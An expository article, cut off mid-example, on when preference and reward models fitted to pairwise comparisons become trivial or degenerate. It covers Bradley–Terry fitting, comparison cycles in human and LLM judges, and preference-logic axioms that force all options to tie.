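# Can preference models learned from pairwise comparisons become trivial?

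## What a learned preference model is and when it counts as trivial

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from the comparisons they make. A person picks the better of two options, then repeats this for other pairs, and a model fitted to many such choices ranks all the options or gives each a number. The approach is about a century old, and for most of that time its main users were psychologists and sports statisticians. Its appeal is that people find it far easier to choose between two things than to grade one consistently.

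Developers of language models now fit a reward model (a neural network that scores an answer given a prompt) to such comparisons. They use the scores to steer reinforcement learning, pick the best of several answers and filter training data (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

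A preference model can fail without obvious signs, either by ranking nothing or by producing precise-looking scores that depend more on the fitting method than on anyone's judgement. A small example makes it possible to define both failures exactly. Readers compare three answers to the same cooking question, A, B and C, two at a time, for a total of 18 comparisons. A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and A beats C in 9 of 10.

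### The comparisons as an ordering

By majority in each pair, A is better than B, B is better than C, and A is better than C. Logicians usually build such an ordering from a single relation, "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent between them when each is at least as good as the other.

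What follows relies mainly on two further properties, completeness and transitivity. A preference relation is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. The majority ordering of the three answers has both properties, but collecting comparisons does not guarantee either.

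Adding a fourth answer, D, without comparing it to the others is enough to make the preference relation incomplete. The missing comparisons don't mean that people are indifferent between D and the other answers. Some gaps have one correct resolution that a little more thought would find. Others could be resolved in several ways, and some will never be resolved. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

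Sören Halldén, whose 1957 book is the usual starting point for preference logic, distinguished two senses of "equally good", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets out. In the negative sense, two options are equal if neither is better than the other. In the positive sense, they are equal only if everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. D is equal to both A and C in the negative sense, even though A is better than C. D is not equal to A in the positive sense, because A beats C and D does not. Anyone who codes a missing comparison as a tie is using the negative sense, probably without meaning to.

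### The comparisons as scores

An ordering leaves out how lopsided the comparisons were. To keep that information, most people fit the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It gives each option i a score s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.10 gives 75% and a lead of 2.20 gives 90%, so scores of 2.20, 1.10 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce the record exactly. This works only because the counts happen to fit the model's rule that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 9 to 1 for A over C.

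Fitting means choosing the scores that minimize the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made, averaged over the comparisons. A model that gives each option a 50% chance has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on any set of comparisons. The fitted scores above have a log loss of 0.431 on the 18 comparisons. Reversing them, so that C ranks first, raises it to 1.65, which is worse than 0.693 because log loss penalizes a confident error more than a 50% prediction.

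Even a perfect model can have an expected loss above zero. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the expected loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the data, and no choice of scores can reduce it. If readers pick A over B only three times in four, even a perfect model can't predict every choice. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, using the standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, and gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often. In the earlier example, the first part is 0.431, and the always-50% model adds about 0.26.

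Real records rarely fit so well. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, each with its own probability, but the model has only 99 free parameters to match them. Fitting the model therefore gives the closest match that any set of scores allows, which may still be poor.

The count is 99 rather than 100 because the model uses only the differences between scores, so one score can be set arbitrarily. Adding 50 to all three scores in the example leaves every difference unchanged, so every probability and the log loss also stay the same. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the two common conventions for removing this ambiguity, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one chosen option's score to zero.

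People compare answers to the same prompt, so adding any constant c(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. That is right for their purposes, since both lead to the same best language model under the usual training objective.

The constant matters when somebody compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large pool of answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, did this with six reward models and 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers, and the average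 helpfulness of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest fall was in a model that had learned from pairwise comparisons, whose loss does not determine the constants. Its constants still held useful information, presumably because of how the network generalizes from one prompt to another. In a separate training experiment, networks that learned only from differences within a prompt ranked answers slightly better than networks that also learned each prompt's average rating (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), but selected a set that people had rated 0.12 points lower.

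### Trivial and degenerate models

A preference model is trivial when it treats all options as equal. If the model scores options without a prompt, this means they all get the same score. If it scores responses to prompts, it is also trivial when the score depends only on the prompt, even if it varies between prompts. Comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt, so the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

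A degenerate model meets its fitting objective, but its scores are set by something other than the comparisons, such as a penalty, the point at which training stopped, or a feature of the options unrelated to their quality. A trivial model is the extreme case of a degenerate one, unless people really were indifferent between the options. These two terms tend to be used for five different outcomes, which need different remedies.

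A model is most plainly trivial when it gives every option the same score. When A, B and C score equally, the log loss is 0.693, although 0.431 was achievable. A heavy enough regularization penalty, which keeps scores near a default, can bring the scores as close to equal as one likes for any set of comparisons.

Scores can also grow without limit. If A instead wins all 14 of its comparisons, a lead of 5 gives each win a probability of 99.3%, a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%, and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. No finite score for A is best, so the score that the software reports depends on when it stops. The size of A's lead is therefore an artefact, though the ordering may be sound. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite best scores exist exactly when the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that you can get from every option to every other by following arrows from winners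 to losers.

Undetermined scores differ from infinite scores, though people often confuse the two. Suppose readers compare D with a fifth answer, E, but never compare either with A, B or C. Adding the same constant to the scores of D and E then leaves the loss unchanged, whereas scores become infinite when the loss keeps falling as they move further in one direction. The free constant for each prompt arises in the same way as the one for D and E, because answers to different prompts are never compared. A neural network will still score every answer, because it computes scores from features that answers share. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that such scores are meaningfully comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

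A model can have a low loss even when its ordering follows an irrelevant feature. If A is 300 words long, B 200 and C 100, a model that adds 1.10 to the score for every hundred words reproduces the 18 comparisons perfectly, with the same loss of 0.431 as before. But it will also rank a rambling wrong answer above a short correct one. The recorded comparisons can't reveal this problem; that would take a comparison in which the shorter answer was better. Similarly, a rule for merging several people's comparisons may return one person's ordering. The result is a valid ranking of the options, but it ignores everyone else's comparisons.

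The last outcome arises only when the model being fitted is itself a language model, whose probabilities over all possible answers must sum to 1. DPO rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. Suppose the model starts by giving the preferred answer, A, 30% and the rejected answer, C, 10%. If training lowers A to 3% and C to 0.1%, the ratio between them rises from 3 to 30, which counts as progress, but nearly 97% of the probability is now on other answers, many of which nobody has compared. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers during DPO training and found that it gradually declined in practice.

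### When a flat ordering is right

Equal scores are sometimes correct. If somebody asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers, and a reward model that strongly prefers one has learned that preference from something other than the question. Malik and colleagues included 102 prompts of this kind in their benchmark. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A trivial model fails this test, as does a model that separates correct answers from each other as much as from incorrect ones. The leading models of mid-2025 scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

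Ties are common in human judgements too, especially between closely matched options. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for pairs of chatbots whose non-tied votes split almost evenly. Analysts often drop ties before fitting a model, which removes their most direct evidence of indifference and makes the remaining differences look larger. They could instead count a tie as half a vote for each side, or use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives ties their own probability.

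Equal scores can reflect either a collapse or a correct finding of indifference, and telling which requires the comparison record. If A has won 9 of 10 comparisons with C, a model that gives them equal scores has collapsed. If each has won 5, equal scores are the best available fit, and no model could get a log loss below 0.693 on that pair. To tell whether a log loss of 0.693 indicates a collapse, one therefore has to know how low the loss could have gone.

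Even then, an even split is ambiguous if the readers had to pick a side. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50/50 record from anonymous forced choices fits three different situations equally well. Every reader may be choosing at random each time, half may firmly prefer A while the other half firmly prefer B, or all of them may consider the answers tied and be guessing because they can't report a tie. Collecting more data of the same kind will never show which situation is the real one. Equal scores are accurate if the readers choose at random or see a tie, but they misrepresent every reader if the group is split into two camps.

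Two changes to the questionnaire would tell these situations apart. Asking the same reader twice would reveal firm camps, because each reader in a camp always repeats her answer even though two different readers disagree half the time. Adding an option to abstain would let readers report ties that a forced choice hides. Saravanan and colleagues show that both changes are necessary to identify all three cases, though they tested their estimators only on synthetic data that they had built to contain the right answer.

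## How transitivity turns cyclic comparisons into indifference

The three cooking answers have a clear order because their comparisons contain no cycle. If C had beaten A instead, the majorities would put A above B, B above C and C above A, and no ranking from best to worst would agree with all three. The effect of such a cycle on a preference relation depends on how we interpret each judgement.

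### Reading each judgement as "at least as good as"

The cautious way to record a win for A over B is "A is at least as good as B", which leaves open whether they are equally good. To turn a collection of such statements into a preference relation, we add every statement that follows by transitivity until no new ones appear. The result is called the transitive closure of the comparisons. In it, X is at least as good as Y exactly when a path of arrows leads from X to Y in the comparison graph.

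If two options X and Y are on the same cycle, following the arrows from X leads to Y, so X is at least as good as Y. Continuing from Y leads back to X, so Y is also at least as good as X, which is the definition of indifference between them. This holds for a cycle of any length, and further comparisons can't undo the tie, because taking the closure only adds statements.

If the graph is strongly connected, this argument covers every pair, so the whole ordering is trivial. The converse also holds. If the graph is not strongly connected, there are some X and Y with no route from X to Y, so the closure lacks "X is at least as good as Y" and the two are not indifferent. A complete ordering with two tiers can even fit all the judgements and rank Y above X. The bottom tier contains X and everything reachable from X, and the top tier contains everything else, including Y. No arrow runs from the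 bottom tier to the top one, because its endpoint would be reachable from X and so would belong at the bottom. Every winner is therefore in the same tier as the loser or a higher one. So the closure is trivial exactly when the comparison graph is strongly connected, which is the same condition that Ford's theorem requires for finite Bradley–Terry scores.

### One reversed judgement among ten

Suppose a reader compares five answers, A to E, in all ten pairs. Nine of her judgements fit the order A, B, C, D, E, but she makes a mistake on the easiest pair and picks E over A. Her preferences now form a cycle from A through B, C, D and E back to A, so all five answers are tied under transitive closure.

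The damage depends on which judgement she gets wrong. If she reverses two neighbours, such as B and C, they swap places and no cycle appears. If she reverses A and C, then A, B and C are tied, but D and E stay below them. Reversing any two answers that aren't neighbours ties them with everything ranked between them, so the most damaging mistake is to reverse the best and worst answers, which ties every answer.

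Standard measures of consistency can miss this. A circular triad is a set of three options whose judgements form a cycle, and Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting them in 1940 as a test of a judge's reliability. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the formula for n options that someone has compared in every pair. If option i wins s_i comparisons, the number of circular triads is

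T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s_i, 2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest number of circular triads that n options allow. With E over A, the five answers have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so T = 10 − 7 = 3. The maximum is 5, which makes the coefficient 0.4, a poor score that would probably alert somebody.

With a hundred options, the same error is hard to notice. Reversing only the comparison between the top and bottom options makes 98 of the 161,700 triads circular and gives a coefficient of consistence of 0.998, but the transitive closure still ties all hundred options.

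### Reading each judgement as "better than"

The reader was asked which answer was better, so recording her judgements as "at least as good as" loses part of what she meant. Recording them as strict preferences keeps that part, but then no ordering can satisfy all the judgements in the cycle. By transitivity, they imply that A is better than A, which would mean that A both is and is not at least as good as itself.

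Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, prove that a record mixing weak and strict statements is inconsistent exactly when some cycle contains at least one strict statement. In a strongly connected record, every arrow lies on a cycle, because some route leads from the loser back to the winner. Even one strict statement therefore produces a contradiction, and if all the statements are weak, all the options tie.

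In classical logic, a conclusion follows from premises if it holds in every case where the premises hold. No ordering satisfies a contradictory record, so every conclusion follows from it. The record implies that A is better than E and that E is better than A. It also implies that, of two answers nobody has compared, each is better than the other.

The weak reading therefore leaves too few preferences, while the strict reading yields too many. If three options out of a hundred form a cycle, the weak reading ties those three and leaves the rest of the order unchanged, but the strict reading makes the whole record useless for inference. The contradiction is easy to detect, though, because a program that searches for an ordering that fits every comparison won't find one. An analyst could easily mistake a tie from a cycle for real indifference, because it looks like any other tie.

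### Keeping only what every ordering supports

One cautious response is to start from a set of orderings the person might plausibly have, and accept a conclusion only if it holds in every one that fits her judgements. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2017) take this approach in *Preference inference based on hierarchical and simple lexicographic models*. If every complete and transitive ordering counts as plausible, the approach again gives the transitive closure of her judgements.

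Bienvenu and colleagues show that every consistent record has a smallest relation that satisfies it, containing only the preferences that follow from the statements. In this relation, X is at least as good as Y if a chain of statements leads from X to Y, and strictly better if any link in the chain is strict. For example, if P is strictly better than Q, Q is at least as good as R, and R is at least as good as S, then P is strictly better than the other three, but there is no strict preference among Q, R and S.

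For a plain list of options, a quick search of the graph finds these chains. Finding them becomes much harder when the options are combinations of features, because a single statement such as "other things being equal, I'd rather have a window seat" then covers an enormous number of pairs. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that checking consistency in that setting is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for them. The result also applies to the logic of preference that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1963.

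None of this repairs a cycle, since the orderings that fit a cyclic record either tie everything on the cycle or don't exist. Going further requires allowing orderings that overrule some judgements, for example those that overrule as few as possible. In the example with five answers, the order A, B, C, D, E overrules one judgement and every other order overrules more, so careful inference recovers it completely. In a cycle of three answers with no other comparisons, three different orders each overrule one judgement. No pair is ranked the same way in all three, so nothing can be inferred about which answer is better.

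Bolder inference needs an assumption about how people choose. Wilson and colleagues assume a lexicographic ordering, in which a person looks at the criterion she cares about most and moves on to the next only if there is a tie. Their example is a choice between phone cards, with prices in cents:

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB of data | 18 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Text message | 15 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
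| Minute of calls | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

A customer finds card 1 at least as good as card 2, and card 2 strictly better than card 3. Card 2 costs more than card 3 for both data and texts, so calls must matter most to her. It follows that she also prefers card 2 to card 4, even though she has never compared card 4 with anything and the transitive closure of her comparisons therefore doesn't include it.

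These extra inferences make contradictions more likely. Suppose she prefers card 2 to card 3 and card 4 to card 1. These judgements share no card and form no cycle, yet they contradict each other under this assumption, because the first requires calls to matter most to her and the second rules that out. Allowing her to weigh two criteria equally, by adding their prices, makes the assumption more realistic but weakens the inference. In the original example, she might care equally about calls and texts. Cards 2 and 4 would then tie at 28 cents, and she would prefer card 4 for its cheaper data. Allowing ties also makes the computation harder. Wilson and colleagues give a fast algorithm for criteria in a strict order of importance, but prove that the problem is coNP-complete if even two criteria can share a rank, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

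### How often judges contradict themselves

Cycles are usually rare in human comparisons, though their rate varies a lot from person to person. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 university students compared motives and could call two motives equally important. About 60% of the students never violated transitivity. The average rate was 4% of triads, but one student reached 55%, about what random answers would give (14 of the 27 possible patterns are violations). *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations as relatively scarce.

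Language models used as judges also produce cycles. With two choices and no ties, random answers would make a quarter of all triads circular. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that 4.0% of GPT-4-Turbo's triads were circular when the three models it judged differed clearly in ability, and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was between 21% and 23% however far apart the models were, not much better than guessing. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Newer models may well do better.

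Many inputs can have cycles even when only a few percent of triads are circular on average. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. When the models judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were circular, but 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one cycle. For one article, 30% of one judge's triads were circular. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports cycles in 64% of GPT-4o's comparison graphs for a set of programming problems and in 38% for a set of mathematics problems.

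The closure's effect depends on how many options end up in a tied group. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *ELSPR*. They asked Qwen2.5-Max to compare answers in both orders and drew arrows in both directions when the verdict changed with the order. They found that 68% of the answers belonged to a strongly connected group of at least three, not counting groups in which every pair was a tie. Some of this comes from position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer appears first (or second), because each verdict that flips adds a two-way arrow. Xu and colleagues, who averaged over both orders, conclude that position bias explains only part of the non-transitivity.

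Asking a judge to reason before answering seems to make cycles more common. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a judge's comparisons of five summaries contained no cycle. This share fell for all ten models tested when they reasoned step by step, for example from 82.5% to 63.3% for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning leads a model to apply different standards to different pairs.

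Transitivity also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A judge that shuffles the options and answers by that order never produces a cycle, but gives a different ranking each time. Pokharel and colleagues tested three language models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The Llama model had the fewest circular triads within a run, while the Qwen model gave the most stable rankings across runs.

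### Deleting judgements

If cycles come from mistaken judgements, one can remove those judgements. A minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of judgements whose removal breaks every cycle. In the example with five answers, it contains only E over A, because every other arrow points down the order and so every cycle must include that one. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses the size of this set to measure a judge's inconsistency. Every prompt tested gave more consistent judgements than random arrows between the same pairs, but small changes to a prompt's wording changed how consistent they were.

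Finding the smallest set is slow for large graphs, so people often use shortcuts. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) argues that a judgement that appears in many cycles is more likely to be wrong, and removes cycles with a method from 1993, which moves any unbeaten option to the front and any option without a win to the back. When there are no such options, it picks the one whose wins exceed its losses by the most. In the example, A and B both have three wins and one loss. Picking A first recovers the correct order, but picking B first overrules at least two judgements when one would have been enough.

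When the only judgements are three that form a cycle, even an exact method has to choose arbitrarily which one to delete, since deleting any of them removes the cycle. The resulting order looks like any other, but it is degenerate because it depends on how the software breaks ties.

Deleting comparisons to remove cycles has not improved rankings much. Gupta and Kumar computed exact minimum feedback arc sets and used them to repair the rankings. These agreed with human rankings more than a simple count of wins did for one judge, less for another and equally for the remaining two. With eight systems to rank, each difference amounts to a single pair changing places, so this is weak evidence either way. The effect is probably small because cycles mostly involve options of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most of the measured inconsistency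 often matter least for recovering the ranking.

Yu and colleagues cleaned the training data instead. Within each strongly connected group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the judgements that disagreed with this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. With a judge trained on the cleaned data, 50.5% of answers fell in non-transitive groups, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the data. Its agreement with people was only 0.6 points higher.

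### Estimating a ranking before training

Liu and colleagues propose a method, REPAIR, that replaces all the judgements with new ones that follow a single ranking. It ranks the options by win-loss rate, which is an option's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. For the five answers, the rates are 0.5 for A and B, 0 for C, and −0.5 for D and E. Because of the mistaken judgement between A and E, A ties with B and D ties with E, but A and B still rank above C, and C above D and E.

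To test the method, Liu and colleagues took 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of them at random. The share of five-summary sets without a cycle fell from 98.4% to 87.6%. REPAIR brought it to 100%, as it must, and expanded the data to 30,900 comparisons. They then trained copies of Llama-3-8B on the different versions and tested them on 200 new cases:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Five-summary sets without a cycle |
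|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% |
| With flipped labels | 70.3% | 91.9% |
| After REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in transitivity came from training on the noisy data. REPAIR added 3.5 points and left agreement with people essentially unchanged. It also doubled the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing contradictions. Random flips are the easiest errors to average away, since they don't favour any particular answer.

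Liu and colleagues argue that transitivity is useful in itself because sorting algorithms rely on it, but their evidence is mixed. When they used five language models to sort summaries, Phi-3-mini produced slightly better rankings than GPT-3.5, which was a little more accurate on single pairs but much less transitive. Mistral-7B was more transitive than either but produced the worst rankings of the five.

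### When the cycle is real

All of these repairs treat cycles as errors, but some cycles may not be. Suppose a reader judges three answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three. She ranks them, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. She then consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, without making a mistake. Three people who each care about a different criterion would produce the same cycle by majority vote. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, notes that choices can be systematically intransitive when different aspects prevail in different comparisons.

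Economists have disagreed for decades about how common non-transitive preferences are, and several experiments found that random error could explain the cycles they observed. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise. In two datasets, they found that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations reflected non-transitive preferences rather than noise.

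*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether language models' preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. Any preference model that gives each option one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution, including Bradley–Terry, satisfies the condition. The language models violated it significantly on every dataset, so noise around a single ordering can't fully explain their choices. Their cycles may still not be genuine preferences, because a judge that changes its criteria from pair to pair would also violate the condition.

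If a cycle reflects the reader's actual preferences, the weak reading is wrong, because the reader is not indifferent between A and B. Deleting a judgement discards true information. REPAIR gives each of the three answers one win and one loss, so their rates are all zero and they tie again. Careful inference does better because it draws no conclusion about the three, but this is little help to someone who needs a ranking.

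The alternative is to give up transitivity and fit a model that can represent cycles. Scalar reward models can't represent them, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves for cycles in majority preferences. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that every parametric model that can represent a cycle has a non-concave log-likelihood, so a fitting algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution.

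Let f(a, b) be the chance that an option with parameters a beats one with parameters b. If the model allows a cycle, log f can't be concave. In a cycle, f(a, b), f(b, c) and f(c, a) are all above one half. The pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) average to (m, m), where m is the mean of a, b and c. If log f were concave, f(m, m) would therefore be above one half too. But f(m, m) is exactly one half, because the two options are identical.

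Using such a model can also take a lot of computation. A scalar reward model needs 100 evaluations to rank 100 answers. A model that takes two answers at a time may need 4,950, one for each pair, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this quadratic scaling prohibitive.

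## Axioms of preference logic that rule out every strict preference

Transitive closure ties all the options only when the comparisons form a strongly connected graph, but some inference rules tie all the options regardless of the comparisons. The examples below come from preference logic, which studies what follows from statements such as "p is better than q". Here p and q are descriptions that may each fit many options, such as "the answer is short" and "the answer is short or cites a source".

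These rules build on Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) and von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both men wanted laws that would hold whatever the descriptions were about. They therefore had to explain how preferences interact with "and", "or" and "not".

### The axioms of Halldén and von Wright

Both assume that "better" is asymmetric (if p is better than q, then q is not better than p) and transitive. They also assume expansion, the principle that "p is better than q" means that p without q is better than q without p. Expansion sets aside cases where both descriptions apply, because an answer that is both short and well sourced can't help anyone decide whether short answers are better than well-sourced ones.

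Von Wright added two principles. One of them, distribution, splits up preferences that contain "or". *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) gives the example of someone who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train. By distribution, she prefers flying to taking a bus and also prefers flying to taking a train.

Under the other principle, amplification, p is better than q exactly when "p and r" is better than "q and r" and "p and not r" is better than "q and not r". Someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella should therefore prefer it both when she has boots and when she doesn't.

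Slightly stronger versions of these seemingly harmless principles rule out every strict preference. A consistency proof is not enough to rule out this problem, because an ordering in which everything is tied satisfies all the axioms above. Halldén proved that both of his systems were consistent, for example, but that alone doesn't show that they allow any strict preference. Showing that requires an example of an ordering that satisfies the axioms and contains at least one strict preference.

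### Preferences that carry over to each half of an "or"

Suppose we extend the rule about flying to weak preference and apply it to both sides of the comparison. If "p or q" is at least as good as r, then p and q are each at least as good as r. If r is at least as good as "p or q", then r is at least as good as each of p and q. The only other assumption we need is that every description is at least as good as itself.

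1. "p or q" is at least as good as "p or q".
2. So p is at least as good as "p or q" (keeping only p on the left).
3. So p is at least as good as q (keeping only q on the right).

Keeping q on the left and p on the right gives the reverse, that q is at least as good as p. Since p and q could be anything, every description ties with every other. This disjunction proof uses neither comparisons nor transitivity.

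The rule that a preference involving "p or q" must also hold for p and for q eliminates every strict preference only if it applies to both sides of a comparison. Suppose we rank each description by the best outcome that fits it. Anything at least as good as "p or q" is then at least as good as p and as q, so the rule holds on the right. It fails on the left, because "p or q" may get its rank from q alone while p ranks lower. If we rank descriptions by their worst outcome instead, the rule holds only on the left. Both methods allow many strict preferences.

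Logicians usually treat a description as the set of outcomes that fit it, and a similar collapse can occur there. Let "A is at least as good as B" mean that every outcome in A is at least as good as every outcome in B. The rule then holds automatically on both sides, since whatever is true of every outcome in a set is true of every outcome in any part of it. If we also require every set to be at least as good as itself, then for a set of two outcomes, x and y, the definition makes x at least as good as y and y at least as good as x. The same holds for any other pair, so no outcome is strictly better than another.

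Without the requirement that each set be at least as good as itself, the definition is coherent but not very useful. Halpern notes in *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures* that Doyle, Shoham and Wellman used this version in 1991 for a logic of desire and found it too weak to draw important distinctions.

The traveller's preference for flying was strict, and nothing is strictly better than itself, so the disjunction proof can't start from strict preferences. A different argument works for them if we count two descriptions as tied whenever neither is better, and assume that ties are transitive. Suppose p is better than q, and compare p with "p or q". If either were better than the other, distribution would make p better than p, which asymmetry forbids, so they tie. The same reasoning shows that q ties with "p or q". Transitivity then makes p tie with q,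 which contradicts the assumption that p is better.

The doubtful step is treating "neither is better" as a tie, which is Halldén's negative sense of "equally good". Theory B, one of his two systems, uses this sense and makes ties transitive. But it doesn't allow "and" or "or" inside a comparison, so p can't be compared with "p or q".

Von Wright's later paper *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972) suggests a less drastic solution. He holds that preferences between descriptions, when other things are equal, are asymmetric and transitive but don't form a linear order, and he blames much of the confusion in the field on a failure to notice this. The argument fails if p and "p or q" can be unranked without being tied.

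### Adding the same condition to both sides

The second collapse comes from combining amplification with free substitution, the usual rule in logic that any statement may replace a letter in an axiom. Halldén's systems include this rule. The proof assumes that p is better than q and derives something impossible.

1. p is better than q.
2. So "p and r" is better than "q and r", for any r (by amplification).
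3. So "p and s and not s" is better than "q and s and not s" (putting "s and not s" for r).
4. Both sides are now contradictions, and all contradictions are logically equivalent, so a contradiction is better than itself.

By asymmetry, if a contradiction is better than itself, then it is also not better than itself, so the assumption must be false. Since p and q were arbitrary, nothing is better than anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this incompatibility with substitution is why amplification, unlike von Wright's other principles, is missing from many later systems.

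Forbidding contradictions in place of r isn't enough to save amplification. Let r be "neither p nor q", which is possible. Then "p and r" and "q and r" are both contradictions, so step 4 follows as before.

Contradictions also cause trouble for one of the fourteen optional axioms that Halldén considered adding to his other system, Theory A. Under this axiom, if p is better than "q and r", then p is better than q and better than r. Substituting p for q and "not p" for r shows that if p is better than a contradiction, then p is better than itself. Since nothing is better than itself, nothing can be better than a contradiction. This result is undesirable, though it doesn't rule out every strict preference.

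### Bengt Hansson's objection

In *Fundamental axioms for preference relations* (1968), the logician Bengt Hansson examined several axioms that distribute preference over "or", including those of Halldén and von Wright, and proved some of their consequences. He argued that these consequences were too strange to fit what the axioms were supposed to describe, and concluded that preference distributes over "or" only in very restricted contexts, if ever.

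He called the axioms that make "at least as good as" reflexive and transitive the trivial part of the theory. These axioms allow any ordering, from complete indifference to a strict ranking, so he didn't mean that they make all options equal. Presumably he called them trivial because they don't connect a preference about "p or q" to preferences about p and about q. The difficult part was finding further axioms that make such connections without absurd results, and he rejected many of the candidates.

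Hansson thought some of the rejected axioms might be plausible within limits. Stating those limits would take a richer language than ordinary propositional logic. Later logicians have tried such languages, some with probabilities and others with modal operators, which express notions such as possibility and necessity.

### Restricting substitution

The most direct repair is to limit what can take the place of r. In van Benthem and colleagues' version of amplification, r must be a basic statement that doesn't occur in p or q. This blocks both substitutions above, because "s and not s" isn't a basic statement and "neither p nor q" contains p and q. Von Wright could build this limit into his method because he presented his logic as a procedure for testing statements rather than a list of axioms. The procedure applies amplification only to letters that a comparison doesn't already contain.

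The restriction makes the laws less general. Anyone who applies amplification to a new description must first check that it is independent of the ones already in the comparison. The restriction also doesn't block the disjunction proof, which never adds a condition to either side. Blocking that proof requires changing what "at least as good as" means for descriptions.

### Holding other things equal

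Van Benthem and his co-authors supply a meaning that fits von Wright's intentions. In their logic, p is better than q if every p-outcome is better than every q-outcome that agrees with it on everything p and q don't mention. Suppose someone's four possible outfits have these values to her:

| | Boots | No boots |
|---|---|---|
| Raincoat | 3 | 1 |
| Umbrella | 2 | 0 |

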